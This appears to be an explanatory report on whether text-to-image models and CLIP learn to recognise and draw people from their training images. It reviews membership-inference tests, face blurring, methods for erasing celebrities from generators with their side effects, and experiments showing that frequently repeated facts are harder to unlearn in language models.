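SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 Schnell are distilled models, trained to reproduce a slower model's results in far fewer steps. Alper and colleagues ran SDXL-Base for 20 steps per image, SDXL-Turbo for four and FLUX.1 Schnell for one. Distilled models are known to produce less varied images. If a model generates nearly the same face four times for an unfamiliar name, dispersion will be low even though it has learned nothing about the person.

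FLUX.1 Dev has a similar problem, though it is slower, because models tuned for attractive images also tend to produce less varied ones. Dispersion alone explained 55% of the variation in likeness for SDXL-Base but only 22% for FLUX.1 Dev and 14% for FLUX.1 Schnell. Centroid similarity made up for some of the loss. More images per name might also help, since going from two to four raised the share explained by both measures together from 25% to 35% for FLUX.1 Dev.

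The FLUX models also seem to know fewer faces. For the actress Casey Wilson, the two SDXL models had face similarities above 0.37, while both FLUX models were below 0.07. Users have speculated that Black Forest Labs removed names from the captions or replaced the captions with machine-written descriptions, which would rarely name anyone. In its *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), the company says that it minimizes the collection of personal data, "including through deidentification", but does not say whether this covers names in captions.

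A weak result on a FLUX model can therefore mean either that the probe missed a face the model had learned or that the model never learned it. Comparing the output with real photographs can often distinguish these cases, but the face-recognition network used for the comparison agrees with human judgement more closely for some racial groups than for others. When people rated the resemblance of SDXL-Base images to 100 celebrities, their ratings correlated with face similarity at 0.74 for white celebrities, 0.44 for Black celebrities and 0.36 for Asian celebrities. So a low score is weaker evidence that the model does not know a face if the person is Black or Asian.

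### Testing whether CLIP can match a face to a name

Other researchers have tested CLIP, whose text encoder processes the prompts in Stable Diffusion's version 1 models. CLIP also has an image encoder, and its developers trained the two encoders together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors.

*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek et al., 2022) introduced a test called identity inference. The tester needs a person's name and some photographs of them, up to 30 in the main experiments. The tester puts each of 1,000 candidate names into a phrase such as "a photo of X" and records which name CLIP matches best to each photograph. The name matched to the most photographs becomes the prediction for that phrase. The tester does this for 21 phrases and concludes that the person was in the training data if the correct name is predicted for at least one of them.

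This test comes with an experiment that directly varied how often people appeared in the training data. The researchers started from a dataset of 2.8 million image–caption pairs whose creators had replaced people's names with general words such as "actor". They added captioned pictures of 100 celebrities and left out another 100. They then trained 18 CLIP models, covering three designs and six image counts per person (1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 75).

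With 75 images per person, the test detected more than 95% of the included celebrities and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the others. For one model design, ViT-B/32, it detected about two-thirds of people with 10 images each and 24.9% of those with one. CLIP can therefore sometimes learn to link a name to a face from a single picture, although the model saw that picture about 50 times because training went through the dataset 50 times. The dataset was also tiny by current standards.

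Hintersdorf and colleagues also tested CLIP models trained on 400 million LAION pairs, using people whose names appeared in fewer than 300 captions. The largest model identified about three in five of the people named in 25 to 50 captions. There were no false positives, but only eight of the 152 people were absent from the data. A test that wrongly flagged one in five absent people would still have a one-in-six chance of making no mistakes on eight of them.

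In *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, Webster and Furon (2025) repeated the test on a harder set of about 8,000 people. Roughly 7,000 of them had names that appeared more than ten times in the captions of LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-caption pairs, and the other 1,000 served as non-members. When the test was set to wrongly flag 1% of non-members, the original version detected 45% to 55% of members, depending on the CLIP model. At a stricter 0.25%, it detected only 14% to 21%.

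Webster and Furon suspect that false positives were too easy with the list of 1,000 names that Hintersdorf and colleagues built from common American names. If only one name on the list fits the apparent ethnicity of the person in the photograph, CLIP can choose it without having learned to associate that name with the person. Webster and Furon replaced the list with about a million names of living people from Wikipedia and used ten photographs per person. Detection at the stricter setting rose to between 25% and 36%.

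Their main test, identity extraction, is more demanding because the tester has only photographs and doesn't know the name. CLIP must pick the name from the million candidates, and the tester accepts the top name only if CLIP picks it far more often than the second most frequent one. With all available photographs, usually several hundred per person, the test extracted correct names for about 33% of the people from the most vulnerable model, and 99.5% of the accepted names were right. With ten photographs each, the figure fell to 19%. For another large model, it was under 1% at the same precision, and model size did not clearly predict how many names could be extracted.

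Webster and Furon did not break down their results by how often each name appeared. They counted both someone with 11 captions and someone with 100,000 as members, so the one-third figure doesn't show how many pictures of a person CLIP needs to learn the link. The experiments by Hintersdorf and colleagues remain the better evidence on that question.

A newer method needs only the person's name as input, though the tester also needs access to the model's internals. In *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) start from random noise and adjust it until CLIP scores it as a good match for the name. They repeat this many times, measure how close the matches are and how much they vary, and compare the results with those for gibberish strings.

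For one CLIP design, ResNet-50, Cheng and colleagues report 92% accuracy when the model was trained on one photo per person and 90% when it was trained on 75. For ViT-B/32, accuracy was only 68% and 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Because accuracy barely changes with 75 times as many photos, the method may be detecting whether a name appeared in CLIP's training data rather than how well CLIP learned the face. The results also need replication because the paper describes 100,000 optimization steps per name but reports a running time of about 0.6 seconds, which is implausibly fast for the graphics cards used.

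### The limits of blurring faces

A developer might try to avoid the problem by blurring faces before training, as DataComp's creators did to protect privacy in their large public collection of image–caption pairs. Webster and Furon tested whether blurring worked by trying to extract names from two CLIP models trained on DataComp and one trained on unblurred images. They prepared the test photographs in three ways: a loose crop around the head, a tight crop of the face, and the loose crop with the face heavily blurred. The table shows the share of people whose names they extracted at 95% precision.

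| CLIP model | Faces in training | Loose crop | Tight crop | Blurred face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14 | Unblurred | 44.8% | 25.9% | 0.03% |
| ViT-L-14 | Blurred | 36.3% | 2.1% | 0.25% |
| ViT-B-16 | Blurred | 6.1% | 6.1% | 0.51% |

Blurring did not prevent CLIP from learning who people were. ViT-L-14 still identified more than a third of them from ordinary photographs (about a quarter in Webster and Furon's main comparison).

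Much of this ability depended on what surrounds the face, such as the hair. When a tight crop removed these surroundings, ViT-L-14's rate fell by about 94%, while the rate for the model trained on unblurred images fell by less than half. The surroundings were not enough on their own, since the ability almost disappeared when the test faces were heavily blurred. Webster and Furon conclude that the model uses both the face and its surroundings, and that the blurring in DataComp was probably too weak. The same results could arise if the blurring had missed some faces entirely, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

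Hiding a person's face in the training pictures may therefore not be enough to make a model forget them while their name stays in the captions. However, these experiments tested recognition by CLIP. Webster and Furon did not test whether a generator trained on the same blurred pictures could draw a recognizable likeness.

### What a positive or negative result proves

CLIP can probably link a name to a face even when a generator cannot draw the person. The clearest comparison is between two models trained on 400 million LAION pairs. CLIP identified about three in five people named in 25 to 50 captions, while the latent diffusion model's imitation threshold for celebrities is 626 images. Some gap is expected, because choosing the right name from a list is easier than drawing a face. But the evidence is indirect, because the studies tested the two tasks on different people.

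A positive result for CLIP doesn't show that a generator containing it can produce the person's face. CLIP uses both its image encoder and its text encoder to match a photograph to a name, but Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder. Its denoising network has to learn separately how to turn the vector for a name into a face. The two parts may have learned from different images, since OpenAI never published the dataset it used to train the original CLIP. A person could therefore be common in the text encoder's training data but rare in the denoising network's.

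A negative result is weak evidence that a person's pictures were absent from training. At a false-positive rate of 1%, even the best versions of the CLIP test missed about two in five people whose names were in the data. In the controlled experiment with one picture per person, the test missed three out of four people when run on ViT-B/32.

A negative result from a generator applies only to the names and prompts the tester tried. A memorized photograph, for example, may appear only when the prompt resembles its original caption. Testing more spellings, prompts and images makes a negative result more convincing, and recovery attacks are an even stronger test.

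Even so, a negative result is useful before an erasure experiment. If researchers count a person as successfully erased when the generator could not draw that person before the experiment, they will overstate how well their method makes a model forget.

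## How erasure methods remove a person from an image generator, and whom they were tested on

Researchers usually test erasure on people the image generator already draws well. This makes a loss of likeness easy to interpret, but it also means nearly all the results concern celebrities. How far those results apply to someone with fewer training images depends partly on what each method changes inside the generator.

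Most of the tests below use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. Different methods interrupt the path from a name to a face in the denoising network, in the cross-attention layers that feed text into it, or in the text encoder.

### Training the denoiser away from a name

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains the denoising network further so that a person's name pushes the image away from that person's face. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, describe the method as part of a comparison of seven erasure methods. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original network and compares its noise prediction with the name in the prompt to its prediction without a prompt. The difference is what the name contributes, and ESD subtracts it:

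target = ε\*(x, t) − η · [ε\*(x, c, t) − ε\*(x, t)]

loss = ‖ε(x, c, t) − target‖²

Here x is a noisy image, t is the noise level, c is the name, ε\* is the frozen network, ε is the network being trained, and η sets how strongly training pushes the prediction away from the face. Suppose that for one number in the image, the frozen network predicts 0.5 without a prompt and 0.8 with the name. The name adds 0.3, which moves the prediction toward the face. With η = 1, training subtracts 0.3 from 0.5 instead, so the target with the name is 0.2.

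This objective doesn't specify what should replace the face, and sometimes the model generates no face at all. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used ESD to erase one, five or ten celebrities, and software detected a face in only 66% to 74% of the images for the erased names. A model never trained on the person would invent a face, so the images without one show damage rather than forgetting.

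A related method, Ablating Concepts (AC), avoids this by training the network to make the same predictions for the person's name as for a replacement phrase such as "middle aged man", so the name should produce a generic man. Both methods measure success by what the network does when it receives the name, so a low loss doesn't show that the network has lost the ability to draw the face.

### Rewriting the cross-attention weights

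Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training at all. In each cross-attention layer, one matrix turns the text vectors into keys and another turns them into values. UCE replaces each old matrix with the matrix W that minimizes this sum:

Σ ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the names to erase, where cᵢ is the text vector of a name and vᵢ is the old matrix's output for its replacement, such as an empty prompt. This sum is small when the erased names produce the same keys or values as their replacements. The second sum runs over the names to keep and is small when their keys or values stay the same.

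This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the best matrix directly:

W = (Σ vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ) (Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The first bracket pairs every text vector with the output it should have, and the second corrects for overlap between the text vectors. Farashah and colleagues report that the edit takes about two seconds.

A toy example shows how the edit works and how it can alter names it was not meant to change. Suppose each text vector has two numbers and the old matrix is the single row (4, 2). The name to erase has the vector (1, 0), so its output is 4, and the edit should change this to the replacement's output, 0. A name to keep has the vector (0, 1), and its output should stay at 2. The new row (0, 2) achieves both exactly. But a third name, which is on neither list, has the vector (0.6, 0.8). Its output falls from 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 to 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 because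 its vector overlaps with that of the erased name.

After the edit, the text encoder still gives the erased name its old vector, but the denoising network receives the replacement's keys and values. UCE does not change the rest of that network, including whatever it has learned about the person's face. In the test by Farashah and colleagues, more than 98% of UCE's images for erased names still contained a face, so an erased name usually produced an image of someone else.

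### Erasing many people at once

When a prompt names a person, the words after the name also carry information about that person. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, each token's vector depends partly on the tokens before it, so in "Bill Clinton playing guitar", the vector for "guitar" partly encodes Clinton. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this effect by replacing the vector for "puppy" in a prompt with the vector for the end-of-text marker, after which the model still drew a puppy.

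Their method, MACE (mass concept erasure), therefore begins with the other words in the prompt. It solves a least-squares problem much like UCE's so that "guitar" in the Clinton prompt produces the same keys and values as "guitar" in a prompt about a generic person. This step leaves the keys and values of the name unchanged, which protects other people who share part of the name.

MACE then deals with the name. For each person, the original model generates eight images, and segmentation software outlines the person in them. MACE trains a small set of additional weights, known as a LoRA module, to reduce this loss:

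loss = Σ ‖A ⊙ M‖²

A is the attention map for one token of the name, which records how strongly each position in the image responds to that token. M is a mask that equals 1 where the person is and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies A and M position by position. The sum covers every token of the name and every cross-attention layer. A low loss means the name has little influence on the part of the image where the person would appear.

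The training concentrates on the late stages of image generation, when a person's identity becomes clear. In the early stages, portraits of the actors Paul Walker and Paul Wesley are both vague outlines that could become anyone, so changing those stages would also affect portraits of other people named Paul.

Finally, MACE merges the modules for all the erased people. It solves another least-squares problem to find one set of weights that gives each name the output of its own module. A simple weighted average works much worse because the modules interfere with one another. In versions without the emphasis on late stages, celebrities who had not been erased were recognizable in 32% of images after averaging, compared with 62% after the least-squares merge.

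Like UCE, MACE changes only the cross-attention key and value matrices in the denoising network. After the change, the name no longer influences the face region, and the surrounding words no longer carry information about the person. The newer Flux models have no separate cross-attention layers, but *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) finds that erasure in these models also works by suppressing attention to the target's tokens.

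### Changing the text encoder

Other methods leave the denoising network untouched and retrain the text encoder. AdvUnlearn does this through adversarial training, optimizing prompts that bring the erased concept back and training the encoder to withstand them. This takes about 15 hours, according to Farashah and colleagues, and has some of the same side effects as ESD. Only 71% of AdvUnlearn's images contained a face after it erased one celebrity, and 83% after it erased five.

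Text Encoder Alignment (TEA), the method that Farashah and colleagues propose, takes about five seconds to train and uses no attack prompts. A language model writes ten prompts that name the celebrity and, for each one, five replacement prompts that keep the scene but leave the celebrity out. A small network called a discriminator learns to identify which kind of prompt a text vector came from. Meanwhile, the text encoder learns to produce vectors that the discriminator misclassifies, and a second loss keeps the vectors of the replacement prompts close to their original values.

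A mathematical bound motivates this design:

P(person | name prompts) ≤ P(person | replacement prompts) + D

D is the largest difference between the share of name prompts and the share of replacement prompts that any classifier in a suitable class can flag from their text vectors. If the best classifier flags 30% of name prompts and 10% of replacement prompts, D is 0.2. In that case, if images from the replacement prompts never show the person, at most 20% of images from the name prompts can.

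The bound applies only to an average over prompts like the ones in training, so it does not cover a prompt with very different wording. A small discriminator might also miss a difference that a better classifier could detect.

With ordinary prompts, the erased celebrities were recognizable in fewer than 1% of images whether TEA erased one, five or ten of them, and at least 96.8% of the images still contained a face. But TEA removes nothing from the part of the generator that produces images, so anyone can restore the original generator by putting the original text encoder back.

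### The 200-celebrity test

TEA's celebrity experiment follows a test that Lu and colleagues designed for MACE. They chose 200 celebrities whom the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a classifier that assigns celebrities' names to faces, could identify with more than 99% accuracy in portraits generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. They put 100 in an erasure group and 100 in a retention group, and in separate experiments erased 1, 5, 10 and all 100 people in the erasure group.

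The test has two measures. Erased accuracy is the share of images of erased celebrities that the detector still identifies correctly, and retained accuracy is the same share for the retention group. The overall score is the harmonic mean of erasure and retention:

score = 2 / (1 / (1 − erased accuracy) + 1 / retained accuracy)

After MACE had erased all 100 people, erased accuracy was 4.31% and retained accuracy was 84.56%. The score is therefore:

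2 / (1/0.9569 + 1/0.8456) = 2 / (1.045 + 1.183) ≈ 0.898

The ordinary average of 95.69% and 84.56% is 90.1%, close to their harmonic mean. The two averages differ more when a method does well on only one measure. The unedited model had an erased accuracy of 96.48% and a retained accuracy of 93.88%, somewhat below the 99% in the selection rule. Its ordinary average would be 48.7%, which looks like partial success, but its harmonic mean is only 6.8%.

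Erasing more people at once is harder. UCE's retained accuracy fell rapidly when it erased more than ten celebrities, and its general image quality deteriorated too. MACE's overall score also declined as the number of people erased rose from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues warn that this could limit attempts to erase thousands.

People with few training images have almost no chance of qualifying for this test, because near-perfect recognition presumably takes more than the few hundred images at which Stable Diffusion begins to produce a likeness. The detector can also identify only the celebrities it was trained on, so a private person could not be included even if the model drew them perfectly.

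The scoring formula makes it necessary to test erasure on people the model can already draw. If the erasure group consisted of 100 people the model could not draw, erased accuracy would be 0% before anyone edited the model. With a retained accuracy of 93.88%, the unedited model would score 96.8%, above MACE's 89.8% on real celebrities. Extending the test to less familiar people would require a measure that compares each person's likeness before and after the edit.

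Other experiments select people in similar ways. Moon and colleagues used ten international stars. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, trained only on prompts that reliably produced the target. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, erased eight very famous people and still found that the original model drew some of them inconsistently. The similarity between its pictures of the same person under different prompts ranged from about 0.15 to 0.66. They caution that people drawn inconsistently are weaker tests of erasure. The same would apply to most people with few training images.

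### Differences between erased people

The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark reports results separately for each of its ten celebrities. Its main measure, target proportion, is the share of generated images in which the GIPHY detector recognizes the person. Moon and colleagues used a language model to write roughly 10,000 prompts per person, describing much more varied scenes than the usual prompt, "a photo of X". They erased one person at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows the target proportion for the original model and four of the seven methods.

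| Person | Original | ESD | AC | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo DiCaprio | 73.1% | 21.2% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Emma Watson | 72.8% | 14.8% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Angelina Jolie | 58.9% | 12.2% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Brad Pitt | 59.0% | 7.7% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ariana Grande | 60.9% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Tom Cruise | 51.9% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| David Beckham | 66.5% | 5.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
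| Taylor Swift | 73.6% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Elon Musk | 59.1% | 3.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Lady Gaga | 51.6% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

UCE and MACE reduced everyone to less than 1%, which leaves almost no variation to explain. ESD's results vary more, and the people whom the original model drew most reliably tended to remain more recognizable afterward. The correlation was about 0.55 across the ten people, but chance could easily produce that in such a small group. Taylor Swift is also a clear exception, since the original model drew her most reliably and ESD removed her almost as thoroughly as Lady Gaga.

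The order of difficulty also changes from method to method. Lady Gaga was the easiest of the ten to erase with ESD but the hardest with MACE and UCE, though the differences with UCE are tiny. Receler, which adds a small eraser network to the model, left Elon Musk recognizable in 5.8% of images and nobody else in more than 1.4%, but Musk was the second easiest to erase with ESD. If training frequency were the main reason for these differences, the order would probably be more similar across methods.

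A second benchmark allows a comparison between people and other concepts. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) tested 11 methods on 18 concepts, including four people: Donald Trump, Shinzo Abe, Emma Watson and Angela Merkel. For the first measure, a language model describes images from the original and edited generators, and the score is how similar the descriptions are. The score is zero if the erased concept still appears, so a high score means the concept is gone and the rest of the picture is much the same.

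Every method averaged between 0.94 and 0.97 on people, but the averages for objects ranged from 0.49 to 0.96. Many methods did very badly on "cat", "dog" or "frog", but not on "golf ball", "gas pump" or "tench", a kind of fish.

This pattern can't show whether concepts are easier to erase because they are rarer or because they are narrower. Cats surely appear in far more captions than Angela Merkel or tench, but they are also a broader concept than Merkel. They come in many breeds and colours, and people also call them kittens or tabbies, while Merkel's name refers to one face.

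Fuchi and Takagi also tried prompts that describe the target without naming it, using only descriptions that had made the original model produce the target. Most methods did fairly well on this test too when the target was a person, but some failed with certain descriptions of Donald Trump. Trump may well appear in more training images than the other three people tested, but one exception among four people is weak evidence that frequency made the difference. The benchmark also used only five images per prompt, and the descriptions of Abe came from a different source than the others.

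None of these evaluations groups the erased people by image count. The people differ in how distinctive they look, how consistently the model draws them and how unusual their names are, and any of these differences could explain the results. A direct test would use the same settings to erase people with, for example, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 training images, then compare how much of each person's likeness remains. The image counts by Verma and colleagues would cover much of the preparation for this test.

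### Reaching a person without the name

Frequency could affect erasure indirectly. A very famous person has nicknames, job titles and well-known achievements, and a prompt that uses any of them may produce the person's face. If a method only stops the name from producing the face, the other descriptions may still work. A private person has few descriptions that identify them, because one like "an accountant from Leeds" fits thousands of people.

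Shivam and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that such paths exist. Their method, Counterfactual Feature Steering, leaves the model's weights unchanged. While the text encoder processes a prompt, the method measures how strongly each token points toward the person and subtracts that component. For Elon Musk, "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal his name did, and "Founded SpaceX" produced 55%, while the signal for Bill Gates stayed low. These percentages measure signals inside the text encoder, not how often the phrases would produce Musk's face.

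Pham and colleagues argue that erasing a single name is inherently fragile because other phrases can refer to the same person, as "the first Black U.S. president" does to Barack Obama. They propose erasing a person across many prompts, such as "a photo of Henry Cavill waving" or "a photo of Henry Cavill smiling", rather than with the name alone. For UCE, which has no training prompts, they slightly blend phrases such as "an actor" into the name's vectors.

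They added this technique to ESD, UCE and three newer methods (AP, AGE and ACE) and erased ten celebrities at once. A vision-language model then rated how much the images resembled the celebrities, with ratings converted to a 0–100 scale in the table. A good method scores low for erased people and high for retained people.

| Method | Erased, name only | Erased, varied prompts | Retained, name only | Retained, varied prompts |
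|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8 | 5.5 | 31.7 | 46.2 |
| UCE | 4.5 | 2.8 | 31.4 | 24.4 |
| AP | 13.6 | 6.1 | 15.0 | 51.2 |
| AGE | 18.8 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 12.6 |
| ACE | 29.5 | 13.5 | 76.7 | 75.1 |

Varied prompts improved erasure for all five methods. Retention improved for ESD, AP and AGE but worsened for UCE and, slightly, for ACE. More detail in the prompts helped up to a point, but in an experiment with the actor Henry Cavill, the most elaborate scenes made erasure worse. Pham and colleagues suggest that the other people and objects in the prompt dilute the signal of his identity.

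These results show that context matters, but they do not test the idea about aliases and roles, because the training prompts for celebrities all contained the celebrity's name. Only an experiment with the video game character Mario used prompts that left out the name. After AP had erased Mario, the images' resemblance score was 12.7 across all test prompts but 38.1 on prompts that never named him. Varied training prompts reduced the score on those unnamed prompts only to 33.8. If the same holds for people, varying the scene around a name does little to stop a model from generating the person when a prompt leaves the name out.

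The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark also suggests that erasure can depend on wording. Moon and colleagues translated 1,000 prompts per person into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. After erasure with AC, the celebrities appeared in 2.2% of images for English prompts but in 12.8% for translated ones. Celebrities' names usually stay the same in these languages, so the change in the surrounding words probably explains most of the difference. The other six methods did about as well with translated prompts as with English ones, or slightly better.

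Erasing one name can also erase an alternative name if the text encoder represents the two almost identically, as it does with the two spellings of Thandiwe Newton's first name. An edit like UCE's that moves the representation of one spelling should move the other almost as far. A phrase such as "CEO of Tesla" shares no words with "Elon Musk" and is less likely to be affected by an edit to his name.

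The number of paths also depends on more than training frequency. A fashion model may appear in thousands of pictures but have no title that identifies her, while a minor officeholder may appear in only a few but have a unique title. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to vary image counts and identifying descriptions separately, but the experiments by Pham and colleagues and by Shivam and colleagues vary neither.

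### Damage to similar people and namesakes

Erasing one person can make a generator worse at drawing others. The basic cause, shown in the toy example for UCE, is that an edit aimed at one name also changes the output for any name with an overlapping text vector. Shivam and colleagues measured this overlap in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. The cosine similarity was 0.39 for Barack Obama and Joe Biden, 0.46 for Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi, and 0.51 for Scarlett Johansson and Natalie Portman.

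To compare how much each method damaged images of other people, the researchers erased eight celebrities and checked four related people for each, such as Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg for Elon Musk. Their face-based score subtracts the damage to other people from the change in the target's face. Their own method scored 0.64, UCE 0.54 and ESD 0.14. On a similar score that compares whole images, ESD did slightly better than UCE, at 0.26 against 0.20. Backgrounds and other details also affect that score, so the face-based score is a better measure of identity.

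With Counterfactual Feature Steering, images of the erased people had an average face similarity of 0.16 to the original model's images of them, compared with 0.76 for the related people. These averages are less precise than they appear, because they come from only 38 images of erased people and 56 of related people, and the software found no face in 21% of the images of erased people. The comparison also uses the original model's images rather than real photographs, so it measures change from the model's version of each face.

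Erasing a person is especially hard when someone the model should retain shares part of their name. In the 200-celebrity test, Bill Clinton is in the erasure group and Bill Murray is in the retention group. MACE preserved Murray's face, and its emphasis on the late stages of generation seems to be an important reason. When Lu and colleagues removed that emphasis, accuracy for the whole retention group fell from 84.56% to 61.78%, and accuracy for the erasure group rose from 4.31% to 18.70%. They report that the emphasis helps most when the erased names share words with others and otherwise makes little difference.

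Moon and colleagues used a different measure and found more damage from MACE. For each erased person, they took the 100 dictionary entries that CLIP rated as most similar to the name, generated ten images for each entry and counted how many matched the entry. For the celebrity targets, an average of 48% of the original model's images matched, compared with 43% after AC, 37% after UCE, 24% after MACE and 20% after ESD.

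The examples for Taylor Swift include both famous people and general words. The original model drew Hillary Clinton successfully in eight of ten images. After Swift was erased, the number was still eight with UCE, but fell to five with ESD and one with MACE. For "rapper", it fell from ten to six with UCE, five with ESD and two with MACE. Ten images per word is too few to compare methods on any single word, but the averages across all the words show the same pattern.

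The people in MACE's retention group passed the same selection as those in the erasure group, so the model could already draw them recognizably before the edit. An edit that removes a famous person might more easily damage the likeness of a namesake whom the model draws only weakly. The 200-celebrity test cannot detect that loss, because someone drawn that weakly would not have qualified for the retention group.

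## Why often-repeated facts about people are harder to unlearn in language models

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) directly tested how frequency affects unlearning in language models, which has not yet been done for image generators. They trained models on text about invented people, some of whom appeared ten times as often as others, and then tried to make the models forget them. Afterwards, the models answered questions about both groups badly, but they could still complete more of the biographies of the people who had appeared more often.

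### The forget-and-retain loss

Krishnan and colleagues unlearn by fine-tuning a finished model on questions x and their answers y. The training minimizes a loss with two parts:

loss = average of L_forget over the forget set + α · average of L_keep over the retain set

L_keep is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct text. It stays low as long as the model still predicts the retained text well, and α sets its weight. To stabilize training, the researchers also applied this term to the wording of the questions in the forget set. The model therefore still predicts a question containing the person's name well, while the answer becomes less likely.

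They tried three versions of L_forget. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss:

L_forget = log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. If that probability falls from 0.8 to 0.01, the loss falls from −0.22 to −4.6. The loss has no lowest value, so training can keep lowering the probability long after the answer has become unlikely, and this often damages the rest of the model.

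SimNPO, a form of preference optimization, weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely:

L_forget = −(2/β) · log σ(−(β/|y|) · log π(y | x))

|y| is the number of tokens in the answer, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the push weakens. (The full formula has another constant, which was zero in the experiment with invented people.) With β = 0.1, the push is close to 1 when the model is nearly certain of the answer. When the average log probability per token has fallen to −50, it is only about 0.01.

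Refusal training ignores the old answer and teaches the model a new one:

L_forget = −log π("I don't know" | x)

This loss is low whenever the model gives the refusal, whether or not the old answer is still in its weights.

### Ten thousand invented biographies

The researchers invented 10,000 people and gave each a birthday, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work. They turned each set of facts into a six-sentence biography, choosing each sentence at random from 50 possible wordings. They also wrote six questions about each person.

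A sixth of the people formed the high-count group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often as everyone else's. Another sixth formed the low-count group. Half served as the retain set, and the rest were used to measure damage to the models' recall of facts about people in neither the forget set nor the retain set. The researchers trained four small GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on everyone's biographies, but only on questions about people in the retain set. To answer questions about anyone else, a model had to use what it had learned from the biographies.

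By the end of training, the models completed biographies with nearly 99% accuracy and answered about 80% of the questions correctly in every group they had not seen questions about. They learned the high-count group faster, but accuracy on the low-count group caught up, so someone testing the finished models on these questions would have concluded that they knew both groups equally well.

The researchers then unlearned one kind of fact at a time, using only questions and answers. In their detailed example, they used gradient ascent to make the smallest model forget people's employers. Accuracy on the employer questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the researchers had the model continue the start of a biography up to the employer's name, accuracy was about 20 points higher for the high-count group than for the low-count group. SimNPO produced a similar pattern.

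The low scores on questions therefore overstate how much the model had forgotten, especially about the frequent group. Unlearning also harmed question answering in general. For people in neither the forget set nor the retain set, accuracy fell by 25% on questions but only 10% on biographies. Part of what the model lost seems to have been the skill of turning a biography into an answer.

Completing a biography is an easier task, though. Every biography lists its facts in the same order, so when the model reaches the employer, the prompt already contains the person's birthday, birth city, university and field of study. The model may recover the employer from these facts as well as from the name.

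Training went through the data 100 times, so the model was trained on even a low-count biography at least 100 times and a high-count one at least 1,000 times. The experiment therefore compares frequent repetition with very frequent repetition, and it can't show how hard it is to unlearn facts about a person who appears only three times in training.

### Refusal training and model size

Refusal training was the only method for which frequency made no difference, because it removed almost no information about anyone. The models learned to output "I don't know", but their accuracy on biographies never fell below 98% for either group. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models merely memorized the phrase, which had never appeared in their training data.

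With gradient ascent and SimNPO, the high-count group was harder to unlearn at every model size. The larger models stopped answering the questions but kept more of the biographies, so the gap between the two widened as the models grew. This suggests that removal gets harder with scale.

However, for the two larger models, the researchers used a lower learning rate (0.00008, compared with 0.0002 for the two smaller ones) and put somewhat more weight on the retain set. This gentler training might by itself have left more of the biographies intact. All four models are also tiny by current standards, so the trend is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

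### Real facts in OLMo-7B

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-7B, a language model whose developers published its training data. For each fact, they counted how often its two parts, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other. They divided the facts into three equal groups by count. They unlearned facts from either the top or the bottom group and used the middle group as the retain set.

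| Facts | Median count, low group | Median count, high group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |
| General questions | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |

Few of these facts concern people whose privacy is at stake. The general questions include which company published a video game and which continent Canada is in. Mary being the mother of Jesus is among the most frequent facts, with about nine million joint mentions. Even the low-frequency group of capitals includes facts mentioned more often than most private people could ever be, such as Oranjestad being the capital of Aruba, with 44,341 joint mentions.

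The researchers tested the unlearned model with reworded versions of the questions. They also showed it a question with its correct answer and measured how much probability it gave to "True" rather than "False". When general ability fell by a similar amount, the model retained the high-count facts better. In some cases, it stopped giving the correct answer to a high-count question, but the probability it gave to "True" for that answer stayed at 99% or more of its original level.

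This recognition test used only correct pairs, so a model that had become more inclined to answer "True" to everything would appear to remember them all. Testing false pairs too, such as Beijing as the capital of France, would show whether the model still recognized the right answer. The difference between the two groups is better evidence than the high score, since a general inclination to say "True" should affect both.

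The results are also less uniform than the paper's summary of them. Krishnan and colleagues write that low-count facts fell further on both tests in all their experiments. But in their captions for the book authors, they report a clear advantage on only one test for gradient ascent, only the other test for refusal training, and neither test for SimNPO. This may be because books had the smallest gap in frequency.

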